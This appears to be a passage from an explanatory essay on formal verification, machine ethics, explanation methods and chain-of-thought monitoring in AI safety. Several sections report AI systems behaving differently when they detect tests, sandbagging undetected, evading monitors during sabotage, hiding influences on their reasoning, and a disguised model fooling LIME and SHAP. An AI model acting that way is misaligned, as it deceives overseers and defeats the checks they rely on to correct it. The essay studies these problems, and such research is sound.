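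The paper also makes the fair point that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least puts them in writing, where others can challenge them. It then claims that if nobody can build a sufficiently accurate model, it is presumably impossible to ensure that the system meets its specification at all. But drug companies show that a medicine is safe enough by giving it to thousands of people in trials, without a molecular model of the body. Trials can't rule out every rare side effect, but they provide evidence about the real world.

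The paper also argues that an AI system powerful enough to endanger humanity must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This inference seems hasty, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while the defenders' model has to cover every plan that might work. The AI's knowledge could also be spread across its weights in a form that nobody can audit.

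Hatfield-Dodds also objects to Tegmark's plan to replace neural networks with verified software. He doubts that hand-checkable programs will match networks at the tasks networks do best. He also thinks that a world with only passive AI tools would be unstable, because a user could turn a tool into an agent with a short loop of ordinary code that queries the tool for the next action, has a robot carry it out, and repeats.

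### Bridges, landers and helicopters

Dickson also argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules to reason from, and that past proofs have not covered physical outcomes. When NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars, the only guarantee was that its onboard software would run as designed. Nobody had proven that the landing would succeed, or that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software.

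Omohundro has replied that physicists do have a complete theory of everything that happens in everyday life, and that engineers have reliable simplified models with known limits. The world has about five million bridges, and they rarely fall down. Engineers could write their design rules in Lean, and a proof checker could confirm that a new bridge follows them. Anyone could repeat the check, so nobody would have to trust a particular expert.

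Knowing that a bridge design follows the rules would be useful, but the rules are written for designers who want the bridge to stand. An AI that wanted it to collapse could follow all of them and exploit whatever they leave out. Accidents can also cause failures that the rules don't cover. In 2024 a container ship lost power and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, and the bridge collapsed, killing six people. A proof that the bridge could carry its traffic would have been correct but would not have prevented the collapse. Omohundro discusses this case and accepts that in general nobody can prevent physical failures. He wants engineers to bound their probability accurately and limit the damage.

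Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges to argue for theory over trial and error. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering knowledge later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. These figures are good evidence that mathematical models save lives. But the improvement came without machine-checked proofs of safety, so it doesn't show that such proofs are necessary.

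The best precedent for verified software in a physical machine may be HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Ammann says in *Safeguarded AI* that components such as the seL4 microkernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the proofs were about the software. They could help to stop a hacker from taking over the helicopter, but they couldn't guarantee that it would never crash, so Dickson's point about precedents still stands.

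### What counts as a guarantee?

Some of these disagreements are about facts, and experience will settle them. One is whether biologists will find a way to predict from a sequence, with a known limit on the error, whether a virus can enter human cells. Another is how soon AI will help with writing models and specifications. Dickson doubts that it will help much until it is dangerous, while *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* expects AI assistants to speed up this work soon.

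Some of the disagreement is about the word "guarantee". Dickson says that claims about rough estimates of failure rates would be much more reasonable, but that advocates mostly promise failure rates of zero. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that the framework doesn't promise "100% safety", and gives the example of a guarantee that a component has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding a certain temperature. It also counts calculations as guarantees if they would reach a correct bound after running for long enough, although it admits that the figure they give at any particular moment, which most people would call an estimate, may be wrong.

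Dickson's description does fit Tegmark and Omohundro, who write of a "guaranteed solution to the control problem" and of AI that can't do what is provably impossible. There is less disagreement about the underlying logic. Even *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a post sympathetic to formal methods, accepts that no proof about software establishes that the software's specification fits the world.

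The defence of the framework also narrows its scope considerably. It recommends the approach for fields with solid science and no chaotic behaviour, such as managing electrical grids and supply chains. It rules out chatbots, because ordinary language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety, and describes the approach as less suitable for problems that depend on individual behaviour. It also requires that the AI not be capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. That limit is sensible, but Tegmark and Omohundro's argument was supposed to work however intelligent the opponent became.

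### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme based on this idea, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme, whose first director was Dalrymple, has run since mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified gatekeeper, which checks the AI's outputs before they take effect.

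In late 2025 ARIA dropped the programme's plan to develop specialised AI systems and moved the £18 million set aside for it to software tools for modelling and proof. It then made cybersecurity the main application and cancelled a planned funding call for physical systems, though existing projects could continue. ARIA says it changed direction because AI had advanced faster than it expected, which disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who took over as programme director when Dalrymple became technical adviser, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely.

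ARIA (2025) also gave two practical reasons for the change. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once had dedicated wires, which makes them easier to attack, and researchers get feedback much faster in information technology. The best-known programme in the field now focuses mainly on software, where even Dickson agrees that proofs can work, but this doesn't show that proofs about physical systems are impossible.

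Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets. One kind of specification she wants to support limits how much an AI system may raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For example, an electricity company might require that an AI controller add no more than 0.01 percentage points to the yearly risk of a blackout. This is easier to meet than a promise of no blackouts, but it requires a model of the grid both with and without the AI.

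The results ARIA describes for physical applications are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of the processes involved, and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test AI tools. This is a reasonable start on a world model, but it doesn't yet provide a guarantee about deliveries of medicine.

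*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a newer project that illustrates the emphasis on software and that ARIA funded through its 2026 call on cybersecurity. The researchers want to build software for running large language models that comes with machine-checked proofs of correctness. Such software uses many shortcuts to save time, such as storing calculations for prompts that begin in the same way. The team hopes to prove that a version with these shortcuts still computes what it should. Such a proof could rule out errors introduced by the shortcuts but, like the proofs of inference described earlier, it could not rule out false or unsafe answers.

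Dickson and Ammann both point out that someone who receives a proof needs a good reason to believe that it is about the machine in front of them, and not one with different wiring or a hidden backdoor. Ammann lists this as an open problem. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These could link a proof to a particular device, but the recipient would still have to trust whoever made the hardware.

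## Can it be proven that a machine acts morally?

The highest level of specification in Dalrymple and colleagues' framework covers everything people might want in every context, which would have to include acting morally. A claim that a machine provably acts morally could mean that it follows a given moral rule, that the rule is right, or that a learned system has the values its behaviour suggests. Researchers have proven that some machines follow a rule. The other two claims are much harder to support, and better verifiers alone wouldn't make them easier to support.

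### Robots in an intensive care unit

One way to make a machine follow a moral rule is to let it act only when it can prove that the rule permits the action. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes doing this with deontic logic, which adds operators such as "ought" to ordinary logic.

In their example, two robots work overnight in an intensive care unit. Robot 1 looks after a patient on life support and could switch off the machine to obtain organs for five people who will otherwise soon die. Robot 2 looks after a patient in severe pain and could delay an expensive painkiller to save the hospital money. The researchers wrote four candidate codes of conduct and ranked the possible outcomes by hand, with proper care for both patients as the best. They then asked whether that outcome provably follows from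 each code.

| Code | Duty of robot 1 | Duty of robot 2 | Best outcome provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | End life support | None | No |
| J* | End life support | Delay the painkiller | No |
| O | None | Don't delay the painkiller | No |
| O* | Don't end life support | Don't delay the painkiller | Yes |

Code O fails only because it leaves robot 1 free to end life support. The proof for O* takes a few steps, but it assumes that the robots carry out their duties. That is reasonable for a robot whose control program requires a proof before every action, much as a shield would, but it would be much harder to justify for a neural network that only has the code in its instructions.

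Bringsjord and colleagues leave the choice of ethical theory to human overseers. They admit that their approach is "impotent" if nobody can write down an ethical code, and they advise against using robots for life-or-death decisions in such cases.

The logic itself also belongs to the trusted base. The researchers illustrate this with a paradox that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963:

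1. Jones ought to perform a life-saving operation.
2. It ought to be that, if he performs it, he tells the patient he is going to.
3. If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient he is going to.
4. He doesn't perform it.

All four statements could easily be true in a real hospital. But in standard deontic logic, 1 and 2 imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, while 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to, and an axiom rules out having both duties. Because anything follows from a contradiction in this logic, a robot that used it and learned of Jones's failure could "prove" that any action is permissible, including ending life support. Other deontic logics avoid the paradox, and the researchers were working on automating them.

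### An aircraft with failed brakes

Sometimes every available option breaks some rule. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe a program for uncrewed aircraft that handles this by ranking the rules. Normally the aircraft follows plans that engineers have already verified. If none of them works, a separate planner proposes new ones and lists the rules each might break. The program picks the plan whose worst possible violation is least serious, and settles ties by choosing the plan with fewer violations.

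In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A crewed aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, and an airport worker has strayed onto the right-hand side. A higher rank means a more serious violation.

| Route | Rules at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Don't damage your own aircraft (1), don't hit airport hardware (2) |
| Turn right | Don't damage your own aircraft (1), don't hit people (3) |
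| Continue straight on | Don't hit a crewed aircraft (4) |

The aircraft turns left, into the runway lights. The researchers based their scenarios on discussions with a retired air force navigator and a private pilot, but they supplied the ranking by hand. The ranking ignores the degree of harm, so a route that might bruise one person ranks the same as one that might kill ten.

The team verified the program by model checking. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explains that program model checking checks a property against every execution of the actual program rather than of a simplified description. With three routes, for example, there are seven possible sets of available options. The aircraft should turn left in the four that include turning left, turn right in two of the others, and continue straight only if it has no alternative. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*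 (2024) describes such a check for emergency landings, which confirmed that the aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available. The method is still in use. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), the checker examines the operational code before the machine runs it, so it doesn't slow the machine down.

According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the general result is that the program picks a plan that breaks a principle only if all other available plans are worse. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster add the qualification "to the best of its beliefs". If the sensors miss a second worker on the left, the aircraft will still turn left, and the theorem will still hold. The proof also doesn't cover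 the planner, which in the prototype was a hard-coded stand-in for each scenario.

The proof also does not guard against a wrong ranking. The prototype's published code for the brake failure numbers the four rules in the opposite order, with hitting a crewed aircraft as the least serious. This is probably a slip in the listing, since the program did turn left. But with those numbers and the paper's definition, the aircraft would continue straight towards the crewed one, and a model checker would correctly confirm that it had chosen the most ethical plan under its policy.

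### Can the rule be proven right?

That mistake is easy to recognise because almost everyone agrees that hitting people is worse than hitting runway lights. Proving that they are right is much harder. David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step. For example, "the patient will die without life support" doesn't imply that a robot ought to keep it on. A proof checker would reject that argument unless it included another premise, such as "robots ought not to let patients die".

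Standard deontic logic produces some duties without moral premises, because one of its rules turns every provable statement P into "it ought to be that P". But statements provable by logic alone are true whatever anyone does, so no robot could violate these duties. One example is "it ought to be that the patient is either alive or not alive".

A practical reply to Hume is that people can start from premises they already share. Doctors and patients who disagree about a lot might all accept that nobody may kill one patient to save five others, and a proof can show what else follows from that premise. Mathematics also starts from unproven premises, such as Lean's three axioms. But moral premises are far more controversial, and some utilitarians would accept killing the patient.

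In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) try to use weaker premises. They treat actions as based on reasons and derive ethical principles from the formal properties that reasons must have to be coherent. Immanuel Kant made a similar argument about someone who borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep. If everyone who needed money did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the plan would fail. The approach is attractive because even people with unusual moral views usually want their reasons to be coherent. But "you ought to act only on coherent reasons" is still a normative premise. The borrower could also reply that not everyone does what he does.

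Moral realists believe that some moral statements are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Some of them hold that goodness is a natural property, much as water is H₂O, and that people have to discover this by investigation. Hume's point that an "ought" can't be deduced from facts alone doesn't refute them. If they are right, a machine's moral rules can be accurate or inaccurate, just like its world model. But any proof would have to assume that goodness is a particular property, and there is no agreed experiment to test that assumption.

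### Fairness rules that conflict

Formal methods can also show that several moral demands are incompatible, which is useful to know before building a system to meet them. A well-known example involves COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that, among defendants who didn't reoffend, COMPAS rated black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, its developer, replied that black and white defendants rated high risk were equally likely to reoffend.

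The two findings are compatible. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains the conflict with an equation that holds for any such tool:

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk.
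- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the tool rates high risk.

The equation follows from counting people. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
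| Rated high risk but don't reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

If base rates differ between groups, no tool can equalise all three rates (PPV, FNR and FPR), though people might reasonably demand it, except in special cases, such as a tool that never wrongly rates anyone high risk. The tool could raise the second group's false-positive rate to 0.20 by wrongly rating 160 people high risk instead of 40. But then only half of those rated high risk in that group would reoffend, compared with 80 per cent in the other.

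In Chouldechova's data from Broward County, Florida, the base rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. With the PPV and FNR from the example, the false-positive rates would be about 21 and 13 per cent respectively.

Such differences matter if courts use the ratings. If a high-risk rating added two years to a sentence, then among people who would not reoffend, those in the first group in the table's example would serve on average 0.3 years, or nearly four months, longer than those in the second.

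The theorem doesn't settle which demand to give up. Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The best choice may depend on what the rating is for, since a false positive does far less harm if it leads to extra support instead of a longer sentence.

### Inferring values from behaviour

Nobody writes down the values of a learned system, so people have to infer them, and the obvious evidence is its behaviour. A machine that tries to learn human values by watching people has the same problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that behaviour alone can't determine what a person values, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

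They describe a person by a reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour, mistakes included. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Suppose a man always chooses cake over salad. Here are some possible explanations:

- He wants cake and is good at getting what he wants.
- He wants to avoid cake, but always does the opposite of what he wants.
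- He wants nothing at all and just happens to behave this way.

Each explanation can be extended to fit everything else he does. The second reverses the signs of both the reward function and the planner, and the two reversals cancel out.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program length described earlier. By this measure, reversing both signs adds almost no complexity, and the explanation without any wants is little longer than a description of the behaviour. A realistic explanation, such as that he wants to be healthy but gives in when he is tired, is probably longer because it must specify which of his choices are mistakes.

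This last step is the weakest part of the argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. The shortest description of someone's behaviour may well involve their real wants and biases, much as the shortest description of the planets' movements involves gravity. Simplicity would then count against the explanation without wants. But it couldn't rule out the explanation with both signs reversed, because that one is about as long as the true one.

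To rule that out, an observer could assume that people usually get more of what they want than they would by acting at random. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and describe the need for them as an instance of Hume's point. The observer's assumption is mild, but it isn't enough, because it doesn't rule out that the man values doing exactly what he does for its own sake. People often agree about what somebody wants, so they must share further normative assumptions.

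### Systems that pass the same tests

Repeated testing may not help an AI developer if the model recognises tests, the problem of evaluation awareness described earlier. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, assumes that testers see only finitely many interactions, that models can respond to clues that they are in a test, and that two models behave identically in the tests but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no result of those tests can show which of the two models a developer has.

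The proof is short because its last assumption contains most of the conclusion. The important question is whether training produces such models. Santos-Grueiro illustrates how it could with an agent that has to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has blue guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. An agent that always takes the safe path and one that takes it only when it sees guardrails will both have perfect test records.

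He also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when prompts explicitly signalled an evaluation, and its behaviour changed when the signals were only implicit. Ordinary training methods can therefore be used to produce such a model deliberately, but the experiment does not show how often they produce one by accident.

The paper also gives a more hopeful result:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest possible difference between how often the model does something in tests and in real use. I is the amount of information the model's observations contain about whether it is in a test or in real use. If I is zero, the model's behaviour can't differ between the two. If I is 0.005 nats (about 0.007 bits), the model can misbehave at most 10 percentage points more often in real use than in tests. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percentage points would require reducing I by a factor of 10,000, which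 would be very hard.

A preference for simpler models may favour well-behaved ones, since a model that behaves well everywhere doesn't need a way to detect tests. But following guardrails may be simpler than learning to recognise lava, in which case training could easily produce the agent that depends on guardrails.

Developers can also look inside a model. If two models behave differently in real use, they must differ somewhere in their weights or code. A researcher might find the part of a network that responds to guardrails, switch it off and see what changes. Santos-Grueiro accepts that such evidence could help, but considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects robust good behaviour rather than a habit limited to tests. A dishonest supplier could also hide a backdoor that even someone with all the weights can't detect, as described earlier.

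### "Provably beneficial" AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants to avoid writing down a machine's values in advance. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he proposes that a machine should have the sole goal of satisfying human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from human behaviour. His term "provably beneficial" means, roughly, that a theorem shows people can expect such a machine to serve their preferences.

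*The Off-Switch Game*, a paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, proves a theorem about a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks its planned action has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 40 to the person and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −60.

1. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10 on average.
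2. Switching itself off is worth 0.
3. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 40 = 28, because the person will allow the action only if it is good.

The robot therefore prefers to wait. If U is the unknown value of the action to the person, the general result is:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E stands for the average over everything the robot considers possible. The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options.

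The theorem assumes that the person knows what is good for them and decides accordingly. In the example, if the person decides wrongly more than about 39 per cent of the time, the robot does better by acting at once. If the robot is certain that the action is worth 40, even a tiny chance of human error makes it act. The result therefore depends on the robot staying uncertain for as long as it might be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot with a wrong model of human preferences can make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

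Their result is compatible with Russell's theorems because those theorems assume a model of how people's preferences lead to their behaviour, and such a model contains the normative assumptions that observation can't supply.

"Beneficial" also means satisfying preferences, which is not the same as acting morally. A bully may prefer that others suffer, and different people's preferences conflict. How much weight to give each preference is a moral question, and a theorem about satisfying preferences has to assume an answer.

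The theorems also describe an ideal agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected value for people. To apply them to a large neural network, someone would have to show that the network is at least close to such an agent, and testing its behaviour isn't enough to show that.

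## Do explanations show how a model reached its output?

Developers might look for an explanation of a model's outputs when its behaviour doesn't tell them enough. A bank can list the inputs that counted most against a loan applicant, a chatbot can write out its reasoning before it answers, and researchers can study the values inside a network. Some laws also entitle people to an explanation of decisions about them. But a plausible explanation may not show how the model actually reached its output, and nobody has a list of the true causes to compare it with. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, for example by planting a cause and checking whether it appears in the explanation.

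### Dividing the credit between inputs

Feature attribution gives each input, or feature, a number for how much it contributed to one particular output. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, don't need access to the model's weights. To explain a decision about an applicant, for example, LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on them, fits a weighted sum that imitates the model on data similar to the applicant's, and gives the weights in that sum as the explanation (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, 2019).

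SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. The formula adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and assigns each feature its average effect on the model's expected output. These values add up to the difference between the output being explained and the model's average output.

Suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and returns x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average output is 0.5. If both are 1, the output is 1, and the 0.5 above the average is the credit to divide between the inputs.

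The result depends on the model's expected output when only x₂ is known. One standard version of the method keeps the link between the features. Since x₁ is always 1 when x₂ is 1, the expected output is 1. Another version ignores the link and draws x₁ at random, so the expected output stays at 0.5.

| Feature added first | Link kept: x₁ | Link kept: x₂ | Link broken: x₁ | Link broken: x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
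| x₁ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average credit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

The version that keeps the link gives half the credit to x₂, an input the model never uses. That is reasonable for measuring how much x₂ reveals about the output, but wrong for finding out which inputs the model used. The other version correctly gives x₂ no credit, but it has to run the model on combinations that never occur in the data, such as x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

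### Hiding a biased model

A dishonest company can exploit these artificial inputs. Slack and colleagues used data on 6,172 defendants from the COMPAS case to build a model that rates every black defendant high risk and everyone else low risk. They then trained a second program to recognise the altered copies that LIME and SHAP create, which look quite different from real records. The combined model uses race for real defendants, but when it detects an altered copy, it switches to an irrelevant feature that the researchers had added to the data.

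The disguised model made the same racist decisions as the original for every defendant in the test set, but LIME ranked the irrelevant feature first for all of them. For one defendant, LIME's weight for race went from −0.42 to 0, while its weight for the irrelevant feature went from 0 to 0.42. The attack was less effective against SHAP. It displaced race from first place for 84 per cent of defendants, and the disguised model matched only 91 per cent of the original's decisions.

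The attack requires deliberate deception, so it doesn't show that honest companies' explanations are wrong. Researchers are working on defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025). But a regulator could have caught this model without an explanation, simply by comparing its decisions for real black and white defendants. LIME's explanations would have been falsely reassuring.

### Explanations of random networks

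For images, the features are usually pixels, and the explanation is a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. These maps are easy to believe because they often highlight the object in the photograph.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM produced essentially the same maps however many layers the researchers randomised. Gradients and GradCAM passed the test. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, although the pixels marked as counting for or against the answer no longer matched those in the original map.

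In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits. An edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a network, also produces pictures that look much like some saliency maps.

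*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided BackProp highlighted the right object and passed. A photograph of a single bird may be a poor test because almost any method will highlight the bird.

Passing the test is also fairly weak evidence. It shows only that a map depends on the model's weights, and such a map could still credit the wrong pixels, just as one version of SHAP credits x₂. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier designed to be easier to interpret, whose maps changed a lot when the researchers randomised the weights. The paper takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", which is more than the test can establish.

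### When the credits can't answer the question

A positive credit for income doesn't show that earning more would improve a loan applicant's score, though people often read it that way. Suppose two models use only income. Both score someone earning £30,000 at 0.6, and both have an average score of 0.5. With a single input, SHAP's credit is the score minus the average, so income gets a credit of 0.1 in both models. But near £30,000, the score rises with income in one model and falls in the other.

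Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers any method with two properties, and both SHAP and Integrated Gradients have them:

- The method is complete, meaning that the credits add up to the output minus the average output.
- The method is linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own function.

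If the models under consideration are flexible enough, as neural networks usually are, then for any behaviour near the applicant and any credit, some model has both. Consider any rule for guessing from the credit whether the score rises or falls with income. Let r be the rule's lowest chance of being right about a model whose score rises, and s its lowest chance of being right about one whose score falls. Then:

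r + s ≤ 1

Tossing a coin also achieves 1, since it is right half the time in both cases.

The theorem concerns worst-case models, which real training might never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attribution could reveal if a feature mattered and in which direction to change it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Some simpler methods did better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

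The proposed alternative is to run the model many times. The bank could enter £31,000, £32,000 and so on, leave everything else unchanged, and see how the score changes. This takes more computation and doesn't show how the network works inside, but it lets the bank answer the applicant's question directly.

Retraining a bank's model can also change which feature a faithful explanation ranks first. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" now means that the ranking always decides which of two features matters more. Suppose that training on the data from the earlier example could produce either a model that returns x₁ or one that returns x₂, and that the two models agree on every real input. A faithful ranking has to put x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other, so it can't be stable,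 which would require the same ranking for both.

The proof takes four lines, and Lean has checked it. The paper's wider results start from 16 axioms, but the central theorem doesn't depend on any of them. In practice, the bank might have to give an applicant a different reason after each retraining, even if its decision about her never changes.

### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A 2025 Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested how faithfully this text reflects the way the model reached its answer.

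1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, but add a hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, so check whether the model mentions it in its reasoning.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (2026) reported 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 in a similar test, so these figures depend heavily on the set-up. One reason may be that it is hard to decide what counts as an admission. If a model argues for C at length and then adds that the professor agrees, one judge might count this as admitting the hint and another might not.

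Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested whether models give the same answer to contradictory questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, answer "yes" again when the rivers are swapped, and write a different justification each time. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful.

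Researchers can also insert text into a model's reasoning and check whether the model discloses its influence. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) did this with instructions such as to avoid mentioning Einstein. When the inserted text was extreme, the share of DeepSeek-R1's answers that included the name to be avoided fell from 99.7 per cent to 26.4 per cent, but the model disclosed the inserted reason in only 5.1 per cent of cases. When the text was plausible, the share fell to 43.6 per cent and the model disclosed the reason in 35.3 per cent of cases. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, disclosed it in 1.0 per cent of the extreme cases and 14.2 per cent of the plausible ones.

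The private reasoning clearly influenced these answers, even though the models rarely mentioned it to the user. This suggests that what a model writes before it answers is better evidence of how it reached the answer than its later explanation. *Lie to Me* also describes a finding by Xiong and colleagues that internal reasoning may be more faithful than the visible output.

### Reading the reasoning for warning signs

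A hint that gives away the answer is an unusually hard test of whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its output, because the model can use the hint without working anything out. A model would probably find it much harder to plan a long cyberattack without writing down any of the steps. *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*, a 2025 post by researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, makes the case for using a model's written reasoning as evidence.

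A monitor doesn't need a complete account of an agent's reasoning to detect a problem. If an agent writes that it will delete the logs so that nobody notices, that is strong evidence of a problem, even if the agent leaves out its other reasons. The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence that all is well. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says monitoring written reasoning has helped it reduce its models' misbehaviour. But a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

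That warning now looks justified. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it deliberately performed badly, undetected by the monitors, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage.

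Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9 per cent on a measure of control over its written reasoning, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol. It links Astra's less readable reasoning to recurrent depth, a technique in which a model passes its internal values through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its work without writing anything down. Forkast also reports that monitoring based only on the model's actions has improved, so developers still have other ways to catch misbehaviour.

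The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI reports no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Astra may well behave better, but if the monitors relied partly on written reasoning, a model that revealed less would get fewer flags even if it behaved just as badly. OpenAI says the results show the importance of developing ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

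### Changing a network's internal values

Interpretability researchers look inside the network. Finding information there is not enough to explain an output, because a network can store information it doesn't use for the task. They therefore change an internal value while the network runs and see whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary, they calculated the direction in the network's internal values that, averaged over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word or fragment now or later. This tool, which they call the J-lens, can show which words are active inside the model even if the model never writes them.

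In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. This is much better evidence than a written explanation, because it shows that the intermediate step affected the answer.

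They repeated this with 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the predicted answer in 70 per cent of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Another experiment shows why reading a model's internal values is not enough to explain its output. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the J-lens showed the word "Spanish" in every version of the task. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's internal values and asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, Claude answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they made the same swap and asked Claude to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Someone who only read the J-lens might have concluded that Claude relied on the word "Spanish" in both tasks.

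When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active J-lens directions, Claude got much worse at solving maths problems without writing out the steps. Its performance fell substantially less when it could write them out, so the written steps seem to contribute to the answer for problems like these.

### How much remains unexplained?

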